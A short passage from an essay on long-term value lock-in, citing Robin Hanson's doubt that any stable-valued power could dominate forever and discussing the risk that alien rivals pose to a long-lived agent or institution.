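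The agent may also face rivals it has never met. In the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that lasting lock-in would require a power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere, which he doubts any power will manage. He estimates that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

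Rivals are more dangerous than random accidents because they can look for the flaw that all the copies share and choose when to exploit it. The agent also can't measure or lower this risk before it has contact with them. If Hanson's estimate is right, an institution on Earth might go unchallenged from outside for hundreds of millions of years, though it can't count on lasting forever.
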